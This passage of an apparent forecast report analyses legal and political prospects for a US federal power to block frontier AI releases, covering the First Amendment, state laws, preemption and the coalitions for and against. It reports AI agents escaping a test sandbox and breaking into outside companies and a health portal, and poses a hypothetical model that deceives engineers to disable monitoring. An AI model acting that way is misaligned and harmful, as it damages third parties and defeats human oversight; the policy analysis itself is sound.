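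Rules about a model's opinions would be the most vulnerable to legal challenge. Frazier (2026) warns in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* that the First Amendment is an obstacle to regulating the documents in which developers set out their models' values. An official who refused a licence because a chatbot seemed too left-wing would almost certainly lose in court. FIRE (2026), a free-speech group, reports that California's law against election deepfakes (fake videos or audio of real people) has already failed in federal court. A blocking law should therefore list the dangerous abilities it covers and expressly bar officials from considering a model's viewpoint.

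### Hosted access and published weights

Mark and Scher apply much the same analysis to hosted models, which run on the developer's own servers, and to models with published weights, but the speech claim is stronger for published weights.

A developer that publishes weights gives information to the public, as Bernstein wanted to do. Researchers examine the weights, write papers about them and build new models from them. Lawfare describes a comment to the Commerce Department, led by the Center for Democracy and Technology and Mozilla, which warned that export controls on such publication might "unconstitutionally hinder scientific dialogue". Hosted access looks more like a commercial service. Its users have speech interests too, but they can write and read the same things with an earlier model while the new one is under review.

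The government also has a stronger case for blocking the release of dangerous weights than for blocking a hosted model, because nobody can recall weights once they are published. The developer of a hosted model can argue that officials should have tried something less drastic, such as extra monitoring or a release limited to verified customers, but there may be no such alternative for published weights. A judge might therefore take the speech claim very seriously and still uphold the block.

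Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system. This is sensible because the protections would place little burden on the government and a court might require them. Congress could also put the rules on published weights in a separate part of the law, with a clause that keeps the rest in force if a court strikes that part down.

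### Congress's power, delegation and private evaluators

Congress could pass such a law under its power to regulate commerce among the states, and a challenge to its use of that power would almost certainly fail. Frontier developers sell to customers in every state over the internet. Even a model that stays inside the company is part of a national business, and in *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005) the Supreme Court let Congress ban marijuana that patients grew at home for their own use.

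Congress may also let an agency fill in the details of a law if it gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. The test is easy to pass. The Supreme Court has accepted instructions as vague as regulating broadcasting in the "public interest", so SAFE's power to block models that seem unacceptably dangerous would probably pass. Some justices want a stricter test, but the Court kept the existing one in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (June 2025), when it upheld a telephone subsidy programme by six votes to three.

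That case also concerned the power of a private company, which helped calculate the fees that paid for the subsidies. The majority allowed this because the Federal Communications Commission could reject the company's figures. The same principle applies to the private evaluators in the MONITOR and FRONTIER bills. An evaluator may test Heron and recommend a block, but a federal official must make the decision and be free to disagree.

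An AI law that let private evaluators set binding safety standards, or made their approval final, would invite the same constitutional challenge as a federal law on horse racing. That law let a private authority write national safety rules for the sport, and in 2022 the Fifth Circuit struck the arrangement down because the Federal Trade Commission could do little more than approve the rules. Congress amended the law within weeks to let the commission change the rules itself, and the Sixth Circuit upheld the new version.

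Until 2024, judges generally accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear law. *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* ended this practice, and judges now decide for themselves what a law means. The Supreme Court has also required, most clearly in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), that an agency show clear authority from Congress before deciding a question of great economic or political importance. Mark and Scher have no doubt that approving AI models is such a question, and they conclude that no existing agency has the authority.

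These rulings give Congress a reason to pass a law and affect how it should write one. If a bill covers release and doesn't mention internal use, a regulator could not safely rely on it to stop Northlake's researchers from working with Heron. *Loper Bright* still lets Congress explicitly give an agency discretion. The July version of FRONTIER did this by requiring the Under Secretary to define a "substantial modification". A judge would then mainly ask whether the definition was reasonable and within the limits Congress set.

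An agency must also explain its decisions and respond to the evidence, or a court can set them aside as "arbitrary and capricious". Judges are usually reluctant to second-guess technical predictions, which helps a regulator working in a young science. Rule-making is also slow. An agency normally has to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and answer them, and its tests may be out of date by the time it finishes. Mark and Scher consider these procedures a bigger obstacle to licensing than the First Amendment. To reduce the delay, Congress could let the regulator issue temporary testing rules at once and take comments afterward.

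### What two Anthropic rulings mean for due process

The Constitution also forbids the government from taking liberty or property without due process, which usually means notice and a chance to respond. Two courts considered this requirement in 2026 after the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The company had refused to let the department use its models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

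In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for publicly criticising the government, and that they had given it no notice. The department based its entire case on a four-page memorandum, which raised the concern that Anthropic could disable or alter its models during a military operation. Anthropic had no access to the models once the department was using them. It could have easily explained this, but it learned of the accusation only during the lawsuit.

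Four weeks later the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one the other way on a parallel designation under a different statute. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by a technology trade group, explains that the majority called for "more deference" on national security and held that a company can be a supply-chain risk without hostile intent. Judge Karen Henderson's dissent argued that Congress had meant the statute for saboteurs. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, quotes the majority's view that the department "reasonably feared" the company might manipulate its model.

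Neither ruling is necessarily final. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government would probably appeal the first. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the second, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

Judge Lin relied on Anthropic's public statements and did not decide whether its model was speech. Both cases also concern government contracts, where officials have more freedom than when they stop a company from selling to everyone. The California ruling is more useful for a blocking law. It suggests that, except in a real emergency, a regulator should tell a developer what the tests found and let it respond before a block takes effect, because the developer may know something that the officials do not. The D.C. Circuit's decision suggests that judges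 will accept a good deal of official caution if the statute's definition is broad enough.

In an emergency, officials can act before holding a hearing. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a law that required federal inspectors to shut down a mine immediately if it threatened public safety. The mine's owner could request temporary relief, and officials had to respond within five days. Orders to halt AI models could follow almost the same procedure.

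### Takings claims

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes. A developer barred from selling a model it spent a billion dollars on would surely seek compensation, but it would probably lose. In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), the Supreme Court noted that owners of goods for sale should expect that new regulation might make those goods worthless. The developer's claim would be even weaker if the block lasted only until it fixed a danger in the model.

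Access to the company is a bigger risk. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Court held that California had taken farmers' property by letting union organisers onto their land. It made an exception for health and safety inspections, which should cover SAFE's government evaluators as long as they are there to test models. The government may also owe a company compensation if it discloses trade secrets it promised to keep confidential, as the Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). A law that sends Heron's weights to a private evaluator should therefore forbid the evaluator to use them for anything else.

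### Full licensing

Developers would probably challenge a licensing law as a prior restraint on every covered model, including those that turn out to be harmless. They could also challenge vague standards and long delays. They might sue before applying for a license, because the Supreme Court has let speakers do so when a licensing law gives officials too much discretion.

The government's best defence is that the law regulates a dangerous product, as drug licensing does, and affects speech only incidentally. That argument would be fairly convincing for hosted models and tests of hacking ability, but it is weakest for published weights and tests that judge what a model writes.

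The law would be more likely to survive a court challenge if it listed the abilities that justify a refusal, gave the regulator 60 days to decide, and made the regulator go to court to keep a model off the market any longer, where the government would have to prove the danger. Courts would probably uphold a law with all of these features for hosted models, but its chances might be close to even for published weights. A licensing law without deadlines or clear standards would be at serious risk of being struck down.

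### An emergency order with fast court review

An emergency order affects only the model that seems dangerous, so a developer would find it harder to challenge the whole law. America First Policy Institute's *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment* (2026) notes that in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) the Supreme Court criticised companies for challenging social-media laws as a whole rather than in particular applications. Northlake would more likely argue that the order against Heron was a prior restraint imposed without enough evidence, or that officials were retaliating against the company for something it had said.

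The government would answer that it had specific test results and that a judge would review them within days. Suppose the law lets an order last 14 days, the usual limit for a restraining order that a federal judge grants without hearing the other side. Commerce must ask a court to extend the order within that time, and the court has 30 days to decide. If Commerce stopped Heron on 14 April, the decision would come by 28 May at the latest, 44 days later. Courts can work this fast. In the TikTok case, the Supreme Court ruled 32 days after the company requested an injunction.

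The statute should also require Commerce to give written reasons and let the judge review classified evidence in private. It should say how likely and how serious a harm must be, because otherwise a judge will have to invent the standard. Anthropic's October draft, which required an imminent risk and a court order, would be very safe constitutionally because it comes close to what Justice Stewart demanded in 1971. But Congress does not need requirements that strict to stop a hosted model. An order based on a demonstrated ability and a broken safeguard, with prompt review, would very probably hold up in court.

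### Required evaluation without a veto

A law that requires outside testing but lets the developer release the model anyway is the legally safest design, though it would not meet the four-part test. Any challenge to it would probably concern compelled speech. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) warn in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* that forcing AI companies to disclose information may violate the First Amendment, with California as an early test case. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked part of a California law that made social-media companies report how they define and handle hate speech and other controversial content.

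The government can reply that a test is an inspection and that the evaluator, not the company, writes the report. Congress could strengthen this defence by asking companies for facts and access rather than opinions about the future of AI, and by sending the results to the regulator before anyone publishes them. Developers might also object to unannounced searches, so the law should let a company ask a judge to review a demand for access before it faces a penalty. With these provisions, the testing requirement would almost certainly survive, probably even if a court struck down a blocking power in the same statute.

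### Whether these limits make a law less likely

Constitutional and administrative-law limits mainly affect whether a law survives in court, not whether Congress passes it. Members of Congress often vote for laws that may be unconstitutional and leave the question to the courts. In 1996 Congress banned indecent material online where children could see it, and the Supreme Court struck down the main provisions a year later. In April 2024 the House passed the TikTok law by 360 votes to 58 despite First Amendment objections.

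Any court ruling would also come after enactment, because developers cannot challenge a bill in court until it becomes law. A law signed in 2028 might not reach the Supreme Court until 2030 or later, and it would count as enacted even if the justices then struck it down.

The legal limits still give opponents a respectable argument and sponsors a reason to prefer an emergency order with court review to full licensing. This lowers the probability more on the strict reading than on the broad one. Choosing such an order is a simple way to reduce the risk of a court defeat while keeping the power to block a release, so constitutional doubts alone are unlikely to stop a bill that otherwise has the votes.

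## State laws and the dispute over federal preemption

Disagreement over preemption (federal law overriding state law) has probably delayed AI legislation more than any constitutional doubt has. Many Republicans and AI companies want Congress to override state AI laws, while many Democrats and safety groups want federal safety rules. Neither side has been able to pass its proposal alone, so negotiators have repeatedly tried to combine the two in one bill.

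AI companies that want state AI laws removed need Congress, because the courts are unlikely to strike those laws down. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from closely confined pigs, although nearly all the pork sold there comes from other states. A state can probably also set conditions for AI models that its residents use, wherever the developer trains them. But the Constitution makes federal law supreme, so Congress can bar all state regulation of a subject.

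### What the three state laws require

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and puts most duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). These developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and describe the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. They must also regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

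The law concerns "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 people being killed or seriously injured, or of more than $1 billion in damage. Anthropic's October draft uses the same figures, but under the law the risk does not have to be imminent.

New York nearly went further. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature first passed would have required a yearly outside audit and prohibited a large developer from releasing a model if this created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". An amendment removed both provisions, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). It also cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first offence and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The amended text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI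 Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats California's finding that "collective safety" depends partly on developers "taking due care".

Illinois revived the idea of a mandatory outside audit in a law that Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Large developers must hire an outside auditor every year, the first such requirement in any state, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The auditor checks whether the company obeys the law but does not have to test any model.

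| | California | New York, as amended | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Signed** | September 2025 | December 2025, amended March 2026 | July 2026 |
| **Deadline for reporting a serious incident** | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| **Yearly outside audit** | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
| **Highest fine per violation** | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| **Power to stop a dangerous release** | None | None | None |

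The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars large developers from deploying a frontier model in the state from 1 January 2027 unless they file a disclosure statement and pay a fee. This resembles a licence, but the statement lists only the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and officials cannot reject it on the grounds that the model is dangerous. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue.

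California added to SB 53 in September 2026, when Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405. Under SB 813, the state will designate independent organisations to assess new frontier models. AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors. LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, notes that neither law contains the "kill switch" requirement of SB 1047, a broader bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024.

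A federal power to block releases would therefore not replace any existing state power. If Congress overrode the state laws, the public would lose published frameworks, fast incident reports and the Illinois audit, unless the federal law also required them.

### The 2025 moratorium and the December order

The first big attempt at preemption included no federal safety rules in return. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Senate Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, proposed to enforce the ban by keeping states that regulated AI out of a $42 billion broadband fund, according to Reuters' *US Senate debates whether to adopt revised state AI regulation ban* (2025).

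Cruz then negotiated a softer, five-year version with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. It would have let states protect children and artists, as long as their rules did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Shortly before they announced these terms, 17 Republican governors had urged the Senate to drop the plan because it took away states' powers to protect their citizens. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that it was unclear whether the changes would satisfy such critics. Blackburn backed out of the deal, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium (Andrews, *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*).

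Opposition to preemption was weaker than the margin suggests. The moratorium was bound to fail once the deal had collapsed, and even Cruz voted to remove it. The senators rejected a long ban on state rules with nothing to replace them. Blackburn later proposed a preemptive law of her own and called for "one federal rulebook for AI", according to IAPP's *US Sen. Blackburn proposes AI framework to protect children, copyrights*.

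House Republican leaders tried again in the autumn to preempt state AI laws, through the annual defence bill, and failed. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order instead. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, threatened to withhold some of the states' broadband money, and asked for a legislative proposal that would create a single national framework.

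An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and this one did not stop the largest states from enacting AI laws. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act about a week later (Axios, *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill*, 2025), and Illinois and California passed their newer laws in 2026. The order's request for legislation mattered more, because it confirmed that the White House still needed Congress to override state laws.

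### The Great American AI Act

Representative Jay Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat to support a bill that would override state AI laws. The Institute for Law & AI reports that he persuaded Lori Trahan, who said she decided to act because of the cyberattack capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos model. On 4 June 2026, they and two more members from each party published the Great American AI Act as a 269-page discussion draft.

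Unlike the moratorium, the draft offered federal rules in exchange for preempting state laws. For three years, states could not enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Large developers would have to meet federal transparency and audit requirements. CAISI would get a permanent director and $100 million a year for three years, ten times its 2024 allocation, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*. However, CAISI's authority would also end after three years.

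A document from Trahan's office said that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". Roll Call points out that the draft does not distinguish federalizing these laws from preempting them. State attorneys general could still enforce the new federal standards, but state legislators could not strengthen them.

The preemption clause was much narrower than the 2025 moratorium. It left in place general laws, such as those against fraud, and laws about how people sell or use AI after release. But the Future of Privacy Forum expects disputes over the line between development and use. If a state requires chatbots to discourage self-harm, and a company can comply only by retraining its model, the company could argue that the state is regulating development. The clause might even allow a state to ban offering a dangerous model to the public, because that is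 a rule about distribution, while preempting a milder rule about testing the model during development.

Groups representing industry, civil society and labour opposed the package, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). NetChoice, a technology trade group, supported the effort in general but objected to its "aggressive auditing regime". The co-chairs of a House Democratic commission on AI, including Ted Lieu, said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue" (Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*).

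### H.R. 9925 and the Senate talks

On 23 July, seven weeks after publishing the draft, its six sponsors introduced only the frontier-oversight core, as the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* calls seven weeks fast for Congress on any subject. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) presents the bill as a "national, risk-based framework". That suggests a single set of rules for the country, though a national framework can also leave room for stricter state laws.

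H.R. 9925 has not become law. Trahan's December revision leaves stronger state laws in force, and Obernolte has not joined it. He had long looked for a Democrat to support preemption, so the lack of preemption in the revision may well be one of his reasons.

A second negotiation, in the Senate, was over a bill closer to the law this forecast concerns. Cruz, Majority Leader John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, were drafting a bill that would let the government block certain models judged unsafe. Developers would have a "duty of care" to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and could challenge a block in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

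The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have or who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to test their models. If the final text had required those tests before release, the law would have met all four conditions on the broad reading. Cruz described a narrower focus on catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats, but a law with that focus could still count if it covered the leading developers.

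*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that people familiar with the talks considered this bill the only one with a chance before 2027 and thought the senators might introduce it the following week. By early December it was still not among the serious proposals. The talks are nonetheless important evidence because the Republican leader of the Senate was willing to discuss a blocking power as part of a deal that included preemption.

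### A floor or a ceiling

When Congress regulates something, it can treat state law in two main ways. A federal floor sets a minimum and lets states demand more, as the federal minimum wage does. A federal ceiling stops states from going further. For example, states cannot set their own radiation-safety standards for nuclear power plants.

Illinois law and the draft Great American AI Act, for example, set different deadlines for reporting incidents. Suppose that Heron, Northlake's hypothetical model, escapes the company's control, disrupts a hospital's computers and injures a patient. Engineers stop it within the hour, so the 24-hour deadline for imminent threats doesn't apply. Illinois gives Northlake 72 hours to report the incident, while the federal draft would give it 15 days.

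- **With a floor,** both deadlines apply. Northlake must report to Illinois by 4 March and to CAISI by 16 March, and it can meet both by sending the reports together on the earlier date.
- **With a ceiling,** the Illinois deadline no longer applies. Northlake can wait until 16 March, and Illinois legislators cannot change that, even if another hospital is using the same model.

The definitions can matter more than the deadlines. Suppose instead that Heron deceives Northlake's engineers in order to disable the company's monitoring, which clearly raises the risk of a catastrophe, but nobody is hurt. California and Illinois count this as a critical safety incident unless it happened in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the federal draft's definition leaves out such deception. If states could not require reports beyond that definition, Northlake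 might not have to report the incident to anyone.

The draft was stricter than state law in other respects. Its auditors would need a federal licence and would judge every six months whether a company's precautions were adequate, while the Illinois auditor checks compliance once a year. Its definition of an incident did not require actual harm. A federal ceiling can therefore strengthen some protections and weaken others.

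### The case for one national rule

A developer like Northlake cannot sensibly train one version of Heron for Illinois and another for Texas, so in practice the strictest large state sets the rule for the whole country, including people who cannot vote in that state. State lawmakers estimate that California, New York and Illinois account for about 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty (2026)), which is more than any developer could give up.

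The argument is strongest for the power to block a release. If every state had its own evaluators and veto, a model would need 50 favourable decisions, and a single state could keep it from the whole country. The federal government also has the classified knowledge about weapons that some tests require, and the worst accidents would cross state borders.

This argument is weaker when applied to the laws that exist now. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three statutes as variations on one template, with closely matching definitions and thresholds. A company with $500 million in revenue can cope with two reporting deadlines and one extra audit. But more laws may follow. CSIS lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, and a future legislature might revive the release ban that New York dropped.

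### The case for keeping state rules as a floor

The states acted while Congress did not. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would stop legislators from responding to new harms from a fast-moving technology. If federal law limits how strict state rules can be and that limit proves too low, only Congress can raise it, and Congress has taken years to pass anything on the subject.

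Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI proposed a useful test in June: a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". The Great American AI Act draft arguably fails this test because it would have preempted other state rules, including a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, but contained no power to block a model's release.

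State laws also produce information that Congress could use. Ziosi and co-authors argue in a Carnegie Endowment report that California's experience can provide evidence for federal policy. The American Enterprise Institute, usually sceptical of regulation, likewise calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes quickly.

Supporters of a floor have another good answer to the complaint about duplicate rules, because California and Illinois already have provisions to avoid duplicating a federal law. If federal rules on incident reports and audits are at least as strict as Illinois's own, the state must designate them. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal rules instead, and Illinois will treat it as complying with the state law. If the developer breaks the federal rules, it also violates the state law, so the Illinois attorney general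 can still fine it. California has a similar provision for incident reports.

A good federal law could thus remove much of the duplication without a preemption clause, though states would not have to accept a weak one as equivalent. This arrangement is fair for today's laws, but it doesn't protect companies from future state laws, which is what they most want.

### Why the December bills leave state laws alone

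According to Hashim and colleagues, none of the three December proposals would override stronger state laws. The sponsors' politics probably explain much of this. Schiff and Jacobs represent California and would have had to explain to voters why they were weakening their own state's law. Trahan had already seen the political risk of supporting preemption. In the week she published the June draft, Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging her to oppose a ban on state AI laws.

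On an optimistic reading, the sponsors have removed an obstacle by proposing federal powers without preempting state laws. Preemption helped to defeat the 2025 moratorium and turned safety groups against the June draft, even though they liked parts of it. Some Republicans also dislike preemption, including the 17 governors, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, sponsors the SAFE AI Act, which does not include it.

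The pessimistic reading is that, by leaving out preemption, the sponsors have removed the other side's incentive to agree. A federal floor would give companies new federal duties and leave all their existing state duties in place. Obernolte and Cruz, who hold important positions on AI in the House and Senate, have both worked for preemption. The June draft and H.R. 9925 each had three Republican sponsors, while SAFE has one and MONITOR has none. The missing preemption clause may not be the main reason for this difference, because SAFE and MONITOR are also stricter.

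H.R. 9925 contained emergency orders, which suggests that a blocking power alone does not drive all Republicans away. The Senate talks suggest the same. In both chambers, the Republicans willing to discuss stopping a model also wanted a national rule. The pessimistic reading therefore seems more accurate for any bill that needs substantial Republican support, though the sponsors can still offer preemption later in exchange for votes.

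Such a trade is possible because no state would lose a power to block releases. Congress could override only state rules on catastrophic risks from frontier models and leave laws on child safety, fraud and employment alone. It could also copy the strictest state provisions into the federal law, including the 72-hour deadline and the reporting of deceptive models. Companies would get a single set of rules, and safety groups would get a federal power to block releases, which no state has managed to enact. Preemption is not part of the four-part test, so such a law would count even if it overrode all three state statutes.

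A blocking law would become less likely if Congress passed preemption together with a transparency law, much as the June draft proposed, and left the blocking power for later. Republicans and AI companies would then have what they wanted, and Democrats would have little left to offer them in exchange for that power. A three-year freeze on state laws signed in July 2027 would last until July 2030, six months after the deadline for this forecast.

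## Who supports and who opposes federal blocking power

By late 2026 the heads of several AI companies, more than 1,300 of the industry's employees and 20 advocacy groups had asked the federal government to exert more control over frontier AI, but few had explicitly asked for a federal power to block a model's release. Outright opponents are fewer, but they include advisers to the president. Developers who publish their models' weights also fear that a rule written with chatbots in mind would end their work.

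### The incidents that moved opinion

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two outside companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) lists this among the events that changed the debate. According to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, one victim was Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. It had detected and contained the intrusion itself days before OpenAI traced the activity to its own testing, and had already told law enforcement. OpenAI deactivated the unreleased research model involved. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

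Another OpenAI agent had breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, in June. The Australian government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

Neither incident clearly supports a veto over releases. OpenAI never meant to release the research prototype that helped attack Hugging Face, so a law covering only public releases would not have applied to it. That incident is a better argument for controls on internal use. The Medicare breach is mainly an argument for fast reporting, since the victim did not learn of it for about three months.

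Members of Congress have responded with bills, but Congress has not yet voted on any of them. Representatives introduced the AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act two days after OpenAI's disclosure, which is probably too soon for the disclosure to have inspired either text. But proposals became stronger over the year. The Great American AI Act draft of early June included no power to block a model, while all three of the December proposals do. The incidents surely contributed, but their effect is hard to separate from that of the June ban on Anthropic's models and the companies' own calls for a slowdown, which came in the same months.

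### Safety and consumer groups

An unusually broad coalition of 20 organisations wrote to Senate leaders on 16 September. It included Encode AI and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which work on catastrophic risks, as well as Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the conservative Institute for Family Studies.

The signatories argue that AI companies have released products that endanger users and have not been open about losing control of unreleased models. They don't trust companies with that record to write their own safety rules. In the letter, which is on ARI's website, they therefore ask for binding government standards and outside evaluations, and for states to keep the right to go further than Congress.

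The letter does not expressly ask for a power to block a release. Binding standards may imply one, but Congress could also enforce them with fines after a model is released. Such a law could meet every demand in the letter and still fail condition (d). The signatories call their demands a minimum, so they would presumably welcome a blocking power, but they have not made their support depend on it.

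These groups have been better at resisting bills, such as the June draft, than at passing them. ARI's president, Brad Carson, also helps run Public First, a network of political committees with significant backing from Anthropic. Opponents use this link to portray the safety movement as an arm of Anthropic, although several of the groups attacked Anthropic's draft bill in October.

### The employees' letter

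A week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,324 signatures when Willison (2026) wrote about it at the start of August. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

The signatories worry most about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors. A company that slows down alone loses ground to less careful rivals, so each keeps racing even if all would prefer a slower pace. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A government can end the race by holding every company to the same rules and checking that they comply.

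The letter asks for less than this argument might justify. It states that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and calls on the US government to support an international effort to build them, but it doesn't ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause".

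A veto over public releases would also do little about their main worry, because a model can help build its successor inside the company without being released. The letter still has political value, because a lobbyist can hardly tell a senator that only outsiders believe in these risks when the people who train the models have signed it.

### What the companies say and what they have offered

On 4 June, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated "pause" mechanism, according to Axios. In September, Amodei argued for slower development and proposed a three-part plan for regulation in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk both responded favourably.

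The companies argue for regulation on the grounds that commercial pressure pushes everyone towards lower standards and only a common rule relieves it. They also have a legitimate self-interest, since a statute with published criteria is easier to deal with than another unexplained letter from the Commerce Department.

OpenAI's position is less clear. The company endorsed "Pacing the Frontier" in a statement that appears in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. OpenAI said that AI development might at some point speed up so much that the world would need to pace it, and that the company hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. But its president, Greg Brockman, was among the largest donors to Leading the Future, a political network that campaigns for light regulation. His donations are personal, but it is reasonable to wonder whether they or the endorsement better reflect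 what OpenAI would lobby for.

Anthropic has gone further than public statements and given lawmakers a draft bill. After Politico published it in October, people who usually side with the company were among its harshest critics. As Hashim reports, they had several objections:

- Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI warned that evaluators who certify themselves would compete to sell the cheapest and least bothersome audits.
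- Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, argued that a law which overrides state safety rules should at least create federal rules that can change over time.
- Nathan Calvin of Encode said the draft made him "viscerally angry". It would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, so in his view it would probably make a court order against a dangerous model harder to get than under existing law.

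The writer Zvi Mowshowitz thought Anthropic feared the government enforcing rules against Anthropic more than the government failing to enforce them against everyone. That fear is understandable after the June ban, but it is a poor basis for a law that must also restrain less careful developers.

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft's preemption language was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that future policy proposals would address some of the other complaints. Amodei's November plan, which includes a government power to block risky training, goes much further than the draft, but it is an essay. Legislators also need to know who has to prove what before a block takes effect, and the draft heavily favoured the developer on that point.

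### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was President Trump's "AI czar" and now co-chairs his council of science advisers, is the best-known opponent of federal approval. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic in a post of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means an industry gets control of the rules meant to restrain it, often to keep out competitors. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

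Sacks argues that a company with many lawyers can cope with a licensing office, while a new competitor may run out of money waiting for approval. He also argues that officials who must approve every model gain power over who succeeds in the industry. On a March podcast quoted by MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative site, he objected to a "permissioning regime" in which developers "have to go to Washington" before they can release a model. By August he was calling this a "DMV for AI", a phrase Fortune used in a headline. Americans associate the DMV, the office that issues driving licences, with long queues.

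In September he argued that product liability should discipline AI companies instead, and that those worried about the pace of progress could slow down on their own (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He told CBS News that the fears were "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

The employees' central point is that the first company to slow down is likely to lose, and the proposal that companies slow down voluntarily doesn't address this. An agreement among rivals to slow down together might also violate antitrust law unless Congress allowed it. Liability, which the SAFE AI Act includes, is a more serious proposal, but it works poorly for the worst catastrophes.

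The charge of regulatory capture is weaker against the actual bills than against licensing in general. The July version of FRONTIER reserved its heavier duties for the biggest spenders, so few start-ups would have faced them, though it might still slow a well-funded newcomer that was catching up with the leaders. Anthropic's October draft fits Sacks's theory badly because it would require the government to win a difficult court case before blocking a release, and a company that wanted Washington to hold back its rivals would be unlikely to propose that.

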